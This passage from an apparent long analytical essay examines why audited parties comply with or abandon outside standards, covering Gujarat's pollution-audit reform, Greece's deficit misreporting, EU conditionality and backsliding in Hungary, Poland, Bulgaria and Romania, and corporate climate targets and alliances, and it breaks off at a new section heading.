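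Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in chimney gases. The colleges found that 59 per cent did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, the auditors had passed 52 of every 59 plants that exceeded it, so f was about 88 per cent.

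Auditors tended to place readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Re-checks found few plants in that range, which suggests that the readings did not come from plants aiming for it to save money.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75 to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that re-checks put in that range | 19% | 14% |
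| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, gives the fall as 28 per cent. The difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

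The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Honest reporting changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

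Random assignment, central payment at a higher fee and re-checks all began together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and auditors' pollution readings in the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the old system. This is some separate evidence that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise it, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. They could rule out that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked in both systems reported more pollution in the new one.

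Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts would have been weak alone. Let M be what an auditor gains from a false pass, including future business, r the chance of a re-check, and L what the auditor loses if the re-check exposes the lie. A false pass pays if

M > r × L.

If a false report has a 20% chance of being caught, the loss from being caught must be more than five times the gain from cheating to deter an auditor. As long as plants choose their auditors, that gain stays high because a reputation for leniency brings in business. If nobody re-checks the reports, the chance of being caught is zero, and an auditor can keep a higher fee and still file a false report.

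The trial covered one state for two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant. Yet in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor, which also matters for company certificates and for audit duties on AI developers.

### Greece's deficit and the euro

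Greece could not hire or dismiss Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, but Eurostat depended on Greek officials for its data. To adopt the euro, a country had to meet several criteria, including one on its budget. The Council of the European Union (2000) noted in its decision on Greece that a country met this criterion if the Council had no decision then in force finding that the country had an excessive deficit. The reference value for the deficit was 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP).

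The EU Council decided in 1994 that Greece had an excessive deficit, and withdrew that decision in December 1999. In May 2000 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, put Greece's 1999 deficit at 1.6 per cent of GDP. Greece adopted the euro in January 2001.

A new Greek government took office in the spring of 2004 and ordered an audit of the public finances. That September, Greece revised its deficits for 2000 to 2003, and Eurostat (2004) then re-examined the figures back to 1997.

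| Year | Deficit reported before the revisions (% of GDP) | Deficit after the revisions (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The largest corrections to the 1999 figures were for military equipment (0.86 per cent of GDP) and for money the government had put into state companies (0.73 per cent). Without either one, the deficit would have stayed below 3 per cent. Eurostat wanted to count weapons when they were delivered, but Greece said it had no such records, so the revised figures count them when Greece paid. That leaves some doubt about whether the 1999 deficit would have exceeded the limit if weapons had been counted on delivery. Eurostat says a change in EU accounting rules in 2000 explains little of the revision.

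Greece's finance minister, Giorgios Alogoskoufis, accepted in November 2004 that the deficit had not been below 3 per cent in any year since 1999. His new government had a political reason to blame its predecessors, but Eurostat's figures supported his statement. DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004) reports that Commission officials said Greece's euro membership was not in question.

Eurostat had discussed deficit data with Greece far more often than with any other member state, and had published several warnings about the quality of Greece's data. It could ask how Greek officials had arrived at a figure, but it had no legal power to audit the accounts behind it. The European Commission (2004) also found shortcomings in Eurostat's work and in the reporting system as a whole.

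The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 3605/93* (2005) would have Eurostat make in-depth visits to examine the accounts behind a country's figures. Eurostat could also publish reservations about the figures or correct the figures itself. By the end of 2009, it had made ten visits to Greece and issued five reservations.

Even so, in April 2009 Eurostat validated a Greek deficit of 5.0 per cent for 2008. Greece revised the figure to 7.7 per cent in October, after another change of government. The European Commission still had no audit powers, and according to its *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), the EU's rules assumed that national officials would cooperate in good faith and did not provide for deliberate misreporting.

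The statistics office in Athens was not independent of the finance ministry and did not always receive the information it needed. The European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010), an annex to the report, gives the example of €300 million from closed government accounts, which Greece had wrongly counted as revenue for 2008. The state accounting office had the information by April 2009, but its managers did not pass it on. Politicians could also override the accountants. After the change of government, Greece altered the 2008 accounts to reflect a political decision about how to fund a social security scheme. This raised the reported deficit, but Eurostat objected that a 2009 decision could not change how Greece should record 2008 spending.

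The finance ministers whose figures Eurostat checks also help decide its powers in the Council. After the 2004 revisions, they asked for minimum standards of independence for national statistical offices. In 2005 the discussion shifted to Eurostat's own independence. The ministers agreed on an outside advisory board to monitor both, but it didn't start work until March 2009. The European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*, a summary of its 2010 resolution, blames the Council for failing to reform the system after the 2004 warning.

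In July 2010, more than nine years after Greece adopted the euro, the Council strengthened Eurostat's role in verifying national data, as Agence Europe's *Council adopts regulation strengthening provisions on statistics for excessive deficit procedure* (2010) reports.

### Official assessments and independent indices

The European Commission checks whether candidate countries are meeting the EU's conditions, but it also manages their negotiations and proposes how much money they should receive. If it reports that a country's courts are getting worse, it is partly reporting that its own policy has failed. It may also worry that a harsh report will help a member state that wants to block enlargement, or push the candidate towards Russia or China. Officials can avoid these problems without writing anything false by describing the laws a government has passed and saying less about how those laws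 work in practice.

Some evidence from the Western Balkans fits this account. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, *The effects of EU enlargement policies on democratic outcomes*, Toompere (2026) compared the Commission's reports on Albania, Montenegro and Serbia from 2015 to 2024 with indices of the rule of law, political corruption and freedom of expression. The indices come from V-Dem, a research project that scores democracies largely through ratings by country experts. Scores improved in line with the Commission's recommendations only in narrow areas that the EU monitored closely.

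Serbia amended its constitution to reform the courts, but its rule-of-law score kept falling. Albania set up a special anti-corruption body, SPAK, but its corruption scores remained poor. In Montenegro, media freedom improved after the government changed in 2020, while the courts got worse.

A student's comparison of three countries cannot establish why the assessments differ, and the two sources measure different things. The Commission mainly assesses how far a country has moved towards EU requirements, whereas V-Dem scores the general condition of its institutions. A new law may take years to affect how judges behave. An effective prosecutor may also expose hidden corruption, so experts could keep rating a country as corrupt while enforcement improves. Expert ratings are also judgments, which news coverage can influence.

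The Commission has also published findings it would probably have preferred to avoid, including its recent criticism of Ukraine and Serbia. A better test for bias would be whether the Commission judges the same performance more kindly when the EU has a stronger strategic reason to keep a candidate close.

The EU has a plausible motive for such leniency. Toompere draws on the political scientist Florian Bieber, who calls Balkan governments "stabilitocracies" when they profess EU norms but rule through patronage. The EU continues to fund these governments when they make limited progress. If it values their stability, it has less reason to look closely at how they govern.

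### Effort on the measure alone

Toompere calls the pattern in the three countries "segmented compliance", meaning that governments meet the conditions the EU watches closely and neglect those it watches less. This can happen even when the checker is honest. Officials have limited time, and working on a reform that appears in the Commission's report helps the country's application more than working on one that does not. A ruling party that depends on friendly television stations has a further reason to work on the courts' formal rules rather than on media reform. The incentive to focus on the measured items grows as more of the reward depends on them.

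People may also falsify the measure. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh has tested more than six million pupils a year since 2011 as part of a school reform. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024) compared the same pupils' answers to the same questions in the official tests and in independent ones. Achievement was twice as high in the official tests. Within the same schools, the gap was smaller in grades that used several versions of the test booklet and outside markers, which suggests that making cheating harder helped.

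Re-checks can expose false test scores, as they exposed the false readings in Gujarat. They help much less when a government amends its constitution exactly as the Commission asked but keeps pressuring judges, because a second inspector with the same checklist would also find that it had complied.

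## What happens after the reward has been paid

Once a country joins the EU, its government has the reward. The treaties contain no way to expel a member, and a government that abandons its reforms keeps its vote, farm subsidies and access to the common market. In the formula for conditional rewards, p and q are now both close to 1, meaning the government is almost certain to have the reward whether or not it complies, so complying gains it almost nothing. The external incentives model therefore predicts that members will drop the reforms that hurt them unless some other penalty deters them.

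Lock-in means that a reform survives after the outside body has granted the reward that prompted it. Backsliding means that a government reverses a reform it has adopted. Both have happened in the countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, sometimes in the same country at the same time.

### Market rules after entry

In *After conditionality*, Sedelmeier (2008) checked the prediction against data on infringements, cases where the European Commission accuses a member state of breaking EU law. The Commission opens a case with a formal letter, sends a "reasoned opinion" if the government's answer doesn't satisfy it, and can then take the case to the EU's Court of Justice. During their first four years of membership, virtually all the new members had better records than virtually all the old ones.

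Infringement data cover only the breaches the Commission notices and decides to pursue. It notices a missing law more easily than poor enforcement, because governments have to tell it which laws they have passed to carry out each EU directive. The new members' parliaments had just spent years passing EU laws in bulk, so a measure that mostly captures formal compliance would overstate their overall compliance. Cases can also take years to develop, and a country that joined in 2004 had little time to accumulate any.

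Even so, the predicted decline in compliance did not appear on this measure. Sedelmeier suggested that the new members were more sensitive to public criticism and had invested in the capacity to legislate. *Compliance after conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) developed these ideas by describing two legacies of the accession process. Candidates had set up specialised offices to handle EU law, which could make up for weak administration elsewhere. Their officials and politicians had also come to see obeying EU rules as part of being a good member, a link much weaker in the older member states.

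He tested this with fuzzy-set analysis, which involves scoring how fully each country meets a condition, such as having a government that favours European integration, and then looking for combinations of conditions that accompany good compliance. The results suggested that both legacies still mattered, though with so few countries, a different scoring rule could change the answer. If he is right, the good record depends partly on who governs, since a party hostile to the EU has little wish to be a good member.

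### Courts, media and corruption

The prediction did much better on corruption. Kartal (2016), in *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe*, followed 27 post-communist countries from 1995 to 2012 and found that the vast majority of those that joined the EU suffered substantial reversals in controlling corruption afterwards. The 2008 financial crisis struck soon after most of them joined and could explain some of the decline, although it also hit the countries outside the EU. Corruption is also hard to measure because the people involved hide it.

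Kartal found that public support for the EU and pro-EU opposition parties in parliament were together enough to prevent a reversal. An opposition party can win votes by accusing the government of abandoning reforms that voters associate with Europe. Hungary's later history does not fit this finding well. Most Hungarians continued to support EU membership, and pro-EU parties sat in parliament throughout, yet Viktor Orbán's government weakened the country's checks on power for 16 years.

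Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, six years after Hungary joined the EU. It wrote a new constitution, enlarged the constitutional court and filled it with its own candidates, and brought the public broadcaster under political control. In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) took office in November 2015. It refused to seat judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the constitutional court, and later gave politicians control of the body that nominates other judges.

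### Two kinds of penalty

If a member state breaks EU market law and then ignores a judgment of the Court of Justice, the Commission can ask the Court to fine it, and no other government has to agree. For a general attack on democracy, the main sanction is Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which allows the other members to suspend a state's voting rights. They must first agree unanimously that the state has committed a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values. Even a formal warning of a clear risk of such a breach needs the support of four-fifths of the member states.

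The Commission began this procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, which was enough to rule out sanctions. The Council never even voted on a formal warning.

Suppose keeping a rule costs a government 10 a year. If it sees a 60 per cent chance of a yearly fine of 20 for breaking the rule, it expects to lose 12, so it complies. Losing its vote might be as bad as losing 200, but if it sees only a 2 per cent chance of that, the expected loss is 4. The harsher penalty deters less because the government thinks the other members are very unlikely to impose it.

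Weak sanctions are only part of the explanation, because democratic rules threaten ruling parties more than market rules do, both before and after entry. Poland is one case that helps separate the two causes, because it faced a strong sanction over its courts. In October 2021 the Court of Justice fined it €1 million a day over a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges. Poland replaced the chamber the following year, and the Court halved the fine in 2023 because Poland had complied in part. PiS kept most of its other changes to the courts until it lost power.

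Fines also tend to make governments comply with the letter of a judgment. In 2012 the Court ruled that Hungary had discriminated by age when it abruptly lowered the retirement age for judges, forcing out many senior judges at once. Hungary changed the law and offered compensation, but by then it had filled many of the senior posts, and few of the judges got theirs back.

Party loyalty also protected Orbán. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the European Parliament, until 2021. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* (2026) reports that Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat, accused the EPP of looking away for more than ten years.

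### What keeps a reform in place

Even when outsiders cannot easily punish a reversal, people inside the country may be able to prevent one. Veto players usually obstruct reform before entry, but Sedelmeier (2012), in *Is europeanisation through conditionality sustainable?*, found that they can protect a reform once it exists. He studied the bodies that five new members had set up to promote gender equality and asked which lasted after entry.

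His answer was that a body was safe while the governing party wanted it. When a less friendly government took over, the body's survival depended on whether veto players could block its abolition. But veto players could also block reforms that the EU had failed to secure before entry.

| At the time of entry | Later government | Can someone block change? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform in place | Opposes it | Yes | Reform survives |
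| Reform in place | Opposes it | No | Government reverses it |
| Reform missing | Wants it | Yes | Reform stays missing |
| Reform missing | Wants it | No | Government can adopt it |

Sedelmeier found that governments could undo an existing reform more easily than they could introduce a missing one, so the two kinds of lock-in are not equally strong. This gives the EU a reason to insist on difficult reforms before a country joins.

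The study covers one kind of institution in five countries, and a gender-equality office rarely decides whether a government stays in power. Hungary and Poland are harder tests. Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament and could change the constitution alone, so nobody there could stop it. PiS never had a two-thirds majority, and Poland's constitutional court could have struck down its laws, so the party took control of the court first. Veto players can protect a reform only if the government cannot replace or ignore them.

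### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania

In December 2006, weeks before Bulgaria and Romania were due to join, the EU still had serious doubts about their courts and their efforts against corruption. It admitted them on schedule and created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) to keep monitoring them. Commission experts measured each country against benchmarks and published their findings, at first twice a year and later once a year.

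The mechanism had almost no penalties attached. Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2019), in *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*, explain that the accession treaties allowed "appropriate measures" against serious failures, but only for three years. The Commission mentioned only one concrete measure, that other members might stop recognising Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, and never threatened to use it. Bulgaria did lose €520 million of EU money in 2008 because of suspected fraud and problems at the agencies that paid out the funds. Many people at the time saw this as a punishment under the CVM, but the EU can do the same to any member.

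Most researchers concluded that the CVM had failed. A study by Martin Mendelski, one of those Sedelmeier and Lacatus review, found that EU pressure had made Romania's courts more capable but no more impartial.

To check this, Sedelmeier and Lacatus found every recommendation on corruption in the reports from 2007 to 2015. They scored the Commission's verdict on each from 0 (no progress, or an area of concern) to 3 (very good progress or full implementation), which gave them 600 scores. Romania consistently scored higher than Bulgaria and reached high levels by 2015. Bulgaria improved more slowly, and its scores for 2014 and 2015 were below some of its earlier ones.

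The scores measure how satisfied the Commission was, and the Commission had its own reasons to report progress. Bulgaria and Romania also received largely different recommendations, so part of the gap may exist because one country's list was harder to carry out. Sedelmeier and Lacatus found no clear sign that corruption in Romania had fallen.

They attribute Romania's better record to the strong institutions it had built, above all its National Anticorruption Directorate, where young, well-trained prosecutors used their powers. Politicians from several parties wanted to curb them, but the CVM made this harder to do openly, because Romanians trusted the EU and could use its reports to organise against the government.

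Events after 2015 partly support this account. In early 2017 a new government issued an emergency decree that decriminalised some abuses of office. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the government withdrew the decree within days. But in 2018 its justice minister secured the dismissal of the Directorate's chief prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi. Monitoring and public anger could more easily stop a conspicuous attack on the institution than the removal of its head.

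Several member states refused to admit Bulgaria and Romania to the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, until they made progress under the CVM. This gave the two governments a new reward to work towards, which the CVM's designers had not planned. But Sedelmeier and Lacatus thought it damaged the CVM's legitimacy, because other countries had not faced such a condition. The Commission closed the mechanism in September 2023, by which time, according to Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă*, Romania had fulfilled every commitment in the reports. Both countries became full members of Schengen in January 2025.

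### Freezing money

A regulation that took effect in 2021 gave the EU a way around the unanimity rule. The Council can suspend payments to a member by qualified majority if that member's breaches of the rule of law put the EU's budget at risk, so a single ally can't block the suspension.

In December 2022 the Council used this power against Hungary, suspending about €6.3 billion of cohesion funds, which the EU pays to help its poorer regions catch up. According to the Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress*, the Council suspended 55 per cent of the commitments in three programmes and barred new EU funding for the trusts to which Orbán's government had transferred many universities. The EU held back more money under other rules, including Hungary's share of the pandemic recovery fund. It had earlier withheld Poland's share of the same fund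 until Poland met conditions on judges.

Orbán's government made some changes to the courts, and in December 2023 the Commission gave it access to about €10.2 billion, a day before a summit at which he was threatening to block accession talks with Ukraine. He left the room while the other leaders approved the talks. The Commission denied any connection, but the European Parliament sued the Commission over the decision. Hungary no longer had a veto over the frozen money, but it could still use its veto over almost all other foreign policy decisions as a bargaining tool.

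Most of the remaining money stayed frozen until Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026. Dobrev argues that EU funds had sustained his "mafia state" and that it collapsed soon after they stopped. The timing gives her argument some support, and Hungary's economy had been stagnating for years. But the election came more than three years after the freeze, Orbán's government had received billions in between, and voters had many other grievances. For most of that time, the freeze failed to make his government carry out the reforms the EU wanted most.

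### Hungary's money after the election

The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had campaigned on recovering the funds. In late May, about three weeks after his government took office, he and the Commission agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. Hungary had to meet 27 "super-milestones" on the rule of law and more than 100 other targets, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*.

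By November, parliament had changed more than a hundred laws. Hungary applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it. The government also gave more power to the Integrity Authority, which looks for misuse of EU funds, tightened the rules on officials' asset declarations, and dealt with the university trusts.

| Money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
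|---|---|---|
| Recovery fund | €10bn (€6.5bn in grants, €3.5bn in loans) | Commission accepted 126 of 127 targets; payment still to come |
| Cohesion funds suspended in 2022 | €4.2bn left of €6.3bn | Council lifted the suspension on 13 October |
| Other cohesion funds | About €2.2bn | Still blocked, mainly over academic freedom |

Hungary could not recover all of the money suspended in 2022. Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) reports that about €2.1 billion of it had been lost or moved to other uses by the time the Council lifted the suspension. The EU was also still withholding smaller sums over asylum and child protection law.

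Politicians announced far more money than had arrived. Magyar said in November that his government had already brought home 6,000 billion forints, roughly the value of the whole agreement. Origo's *Milliárdok érkezhetnek Magyarországra* (2026) cites treasury data showing that only 162 billion forints, or about €440 million, arrived between the election and October. Much of that was farm support and money for international projects.

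The Hungarian government expected the largest payment in December. The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* reports that the one target Hungary had only partly met was an interim report on how well its tax rules worked. An EU committee of finance officials had four weeks from 20 November to give its opinion, after which the Commission could pay for the 126 completed targets.

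Money influenced how fast Hungary reformed, but probably not the direction. Magyar had promised voters many of these changes, and they weakened a system his opponents had built, so adopting them did him little political harm or even helped him. The freeze is therefore weak evidence on whether money can persuade a government to comply when it expects to lose power by doing so. The freeze may have worked mainly by giving the opposition something to promise, which is close to the mechanism Kartal described.

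The Commission accepted the reforms tied to the €4.2 billion two weeks after Hungary notified it of them. It could read the new laws in that time, but not learn whether prosecutors and procurement officials would behave differently. In HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values*, published in November, Hungarian civil society groups welcomed many of the changes but called them "far from comprehensive". They added that for institutions to be stable, the people who run them also need guaranteed independence.

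Magyar could move quickly because he had two-thirds of the seats, as Orbán had before him. Donald Tusk's pro-EU government, which took office in Poland in December 2023, had no such majority. Within three months, the Commission had cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. Tusk had presented a plan for restoring the courts, but he needed the president to sign the new laws. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, sent important bills to the constitutional court, which PiS appointees still controlled. The EU closed its Article 7 procedure in May 2024, when much of the damage to the courts had yet to be repaired. A veto player had kept the backsliding from being reversed, as one would expect from Sedelmeier's study.

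Hungary's Article 7 procedure never led to sanctions against Orbán, and it was still open against his successor in November 2026. The EPP wanted the Parliament to end it, but social democrats and Greens thought it was too early. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) quotes Dobrev's warning that what happened in Hungary could happen again in any member state. A vote was due in December and would need a two-thirds majority.

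### Probation for new members

The Commission wants a faster remedy for future members. On 6 October 2026 it proposed putting stronger safeguards into their accession treaties, starting with Montenegro's. Earlier treaties, including Croatia's, let the EU act against a new member that failed to apply EU rules on the economy, the internal market or justice. That power lasted three years in the Bulgarian and Romanian treaties, and the Commission wants a much longer period.

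Its main new idea is an "institutional safeguard" against serious breaches of the EU's values or of sincere cooperation, the duty of members to work together in good faith. In the worst cases, the other governments could suspend the new member's voting rights in the Council. The Straits Times' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* reports that the Commission proposed this power for the first 15 years of membership. Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes suspending voting rights of prospective EU members* adds that a new member could also promise, for a limited time, not to block later candidates over bilateral disputes. Such a promise from Greece and Bulgaria would have helped North Macedonia.

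The proposal also covers the months or years between the end of negotiations and entry, to counter the drop in influence that Steunenberg and Dimitrova identified. The Commission would monitor the country during this period, report regularly and propose corrections. As a last resort, the EU could postpone entry.

None of this was law by late November. Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had proposed shortening the 15 years to ten, with a possible extension of five. Calea Europeană's *Președinția irlandeză a Consiliului UE propune reducerea la zece ani* reports broad support for this, though some governments still wanted 15 years and a few opposed suspending votes at all. Others objected that nobody could judge sincere cooperation objectively. The member states approved the outline of a common position in the week of 16 November, and their representatives discussed a first draft of the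 treaty text on 24 November. The draft adds monitoring after entry. Digi24's *Muntenegru ar putea sta zece ani „în probe” după aderarea la UE* says Germany, France and the Netherlands had asked for this. Every member state still has to ratify the treaty.

Governments disagree most about how to trigger the safeguard. Some want unanimity, which would repeat the weakness of Article 7. Ireland suggested requiring a qualified majority to approve a suspension. The Commission wants its proposals to take effect unless a qualified majority votes against them. If 14 of the 27 current members favoured a suspension and 13 opposed it, with half of the EU's population on each side, the suspension would fail under unanimity and under Ireland's rule but go ahead under the Commission's.

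A group of seven states that favour Balkan enlargement, including Austria, Italy and Croatia, says the Commission's version would give the Commission too much power. The voting rules support their concern, because four or more governments can block a qualified majority if they represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France, the Netherlands and any fourth state could therefore let a Commission proposal stand even if the other 23 opposed it.

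The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports that the safeguards, unlike the rest of Montenegro's accession agreement, are not open to negotiation, and that Montenegro must accept them or give up membership. After more than a decade of reforms, it can hardly refuse. But rules that apply only to newcomers invite the same complaint that weakened the CVM, and a future Montenegrin government could use that complaint to discredit a suspension at home. The safeguards would also do nothing about backsliding in the 27 existing member states.

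The power would expire, leaving Article 7, court fines, the budget rule and whatever protection the country's own institutions could provide. A ruling party that wanted to control the courts might wait until then. If Hungary had joined on the terms that Ireland proposes, its probation would have covered Orbán's first four years back in office, when he made many of his most important changes. Poland's would have ended in May 2014, 18 months before PiS came to power. The other members could have extended it by five years, but in 2014 most of them saw Poland as an enlargement success and would have had little reason to.

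## How companies keep or leave outside standards

Companies leave outside standards much more often than countries leave the EU, which only the United Kingdom has done. Some stop mentioning a promise, while others resign from an industry group, take their shares off a foreign stock exchange or wait for a settlement to expire.

A company that has accepted a standard can comply, stay in without complying, or leave. Let B be what membership is worth to it, C the cost of complying and X the cost of leaving. Let r be the chance that someone exposes a breach, and L what the company then loses. Complying is worth B − C, staying in without complying is worth B − rL, and leaving is worth −X. The company therefore complies only if

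C < r × L and C < B + X.

Suppose the benefit of membership (B) is 10, the cost of complying (C) is 6 and the cost of leaving (X) is 2. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent and the loss is 20, the company expects to lose only 1 by ignoring the rules, so it stays in and ignores them. If stricter enforcement raised the expected loss to 8, the company would comply. But if membership then became unpopular and B fell to zero, complying would cost 6 and leaving only 2, so the company would leave, and even stricter enforcement couldn't stop it.

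### Targets that companies set for themselves

The easiest promise for a company to abandon is one it made alone. Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a climate target for 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 came, the airline's financial statements did not mention the target, and Finnair had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

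In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined the outcomes of emissions targets that ended in 2020 at 1,041 companies. They used reports companies had filed with CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

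| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared, with no outcome reported | 320 | 31% | 0 | 0 |

Some companies in the last row had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. But for the companies in that row whose target was a fixed cut in total emissions, the researchers could work out the result from the companies' own figures, and 63 per cent would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies in the row, the overall number that missed their targets would be about 290, or 28 per cent of the total instead of 8. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the other companies had different kinds of targets.

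The share of companies that met their targets is also weak evidence that the targets changed anything, because companies choose their own targets and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020.

Missing a target had almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals on the environment. They checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports or had excused the failures because of the pandemic, and neither explained the result. Yet the same companies' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they announced their targets, and they kept those benefits after missing the targets.

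The three companies whose failures reached the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Over roughly the two weeks after the articles appeared, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8 per cent and FedEx's by 4.2 per cent, after adjusting for the market. Two share prices are weak evidence, but they suggest that publicity can hurt a company. This creates a perverse incentive, because a company that admits a failure risks more than one that stops mentioning it. The researchers found 78 sustainability reports from companies that had missed targets, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the miss.

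Laws that require environmental disclosure did not stop companies from letting their targets disappear. About a third of companies in countries with such laws did so, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it in public. The difference may also arise because companies in countries without these laws claim success more freely.

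### A checker that can only remove a name

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) makes it harder for companies to drop a promise quietly. It is a non-profit that checks whether companies' climate targets are consistent with climate science. A company commits to setting a target and then has 24 months to submit one. The SBTi used to delete companies that missed the deadline from its public list. According to S&P Global, it announced in November 2022 that it would instead keep them on the list with the label "commitment removed".

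In March 2024 the SBTi applied that label to the net-zero commitments of 239 of the 590 companies that had pledged to reach net zero, according to Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies*. The 239 included Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart. These companies had missed the deadline to submit a plan, which is different from failing to cut emissions. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* notes that nearly 60 per cent of them still had near-term targets.

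Difficulty and cost seem to explain much of this. About half of the companies that answered an SBTi survey named emissions from their suppliers and from customers' use of their products as a main obstacle, according to InvestMacro's *Companies are still committing to net-zero emissions* (2024). These emissions are hard for a company to measure and even harder to control. The SBTi had also made its requirements stricter. But companies have reason to blame complexity rather than their own lack of effort, so the survey may overstate how much of the problem was technical.

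The label gave outsiders accurate information, but it brought few companies back. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found that only 17 of the 239 later had a net-zero target validated. Microsoft's *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024) said the removal "in no way impacts" its pursuit of its goals. If a company can keep making its promise without the checker, losing the checker's approval matters only if customers or investors value that approval.

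### The end of the banks' climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 as a group of banks that promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members. After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, six of the largest American banks left, and Canadian and Japanese lenders followed, as TerraDaily reports. On 3 October 2025 the remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership group and leave its guidance online for any bank to use.

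Three causes could explain the collapse, and they are hard to separate because they affected the banks at the same time. First, climate pledges lost political support, and banks had less to gain from one under a government that wanted more oil and gas. Second, banks faced legal risk. Insurance Journal (2025) describes allegations by some American lawmakers that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Third, a bank that kept its promise would eventually have to turn away profitable business.

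A group of state attorneys general, mostly Republicans, began investigating the six American banks over their membership in October 2022, but the banks stayed for two more years. The legal threat alone was therefore not enough to make them leave. The election probably mattered both directly and by making federal action on the antitrust claims more likely.

Cost doesn't explain the last departures well. In April 2025 the members voted for looser requirements, which should have made staying cheaper, but HSBC and Barclays still left afterwards. Many departing banks also said they would keep their own climate targets. Any that meant it saved little by leaving and wanted to escape membership itself. For the rest, leaving made it easier to drop the targets later.

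The Dutch bank Triodos, a committed member, also left after the alliance loosened its rules. Its chief economist writes that it left because the alliance had lowered its ambition (Stegeman, 2025). An alliance that is losing members can relax its rules to keep them, but outsiders can then infer less about a bank from its membership, so the strictest members have less reason to stay.

Other climate groups had similar trouble. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its activities in 2025 soon after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left, according to ESG Dive (2025). Yet Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net-zero targets was still growing and that rollbacks were the exception. Public alliances were easier to attack than individual targets, partly because competition law applies to agreements between companies. But companies can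 drop individual targets without anyone noticing, so a count of targets may miss some rollbacks.

### Responsible Care

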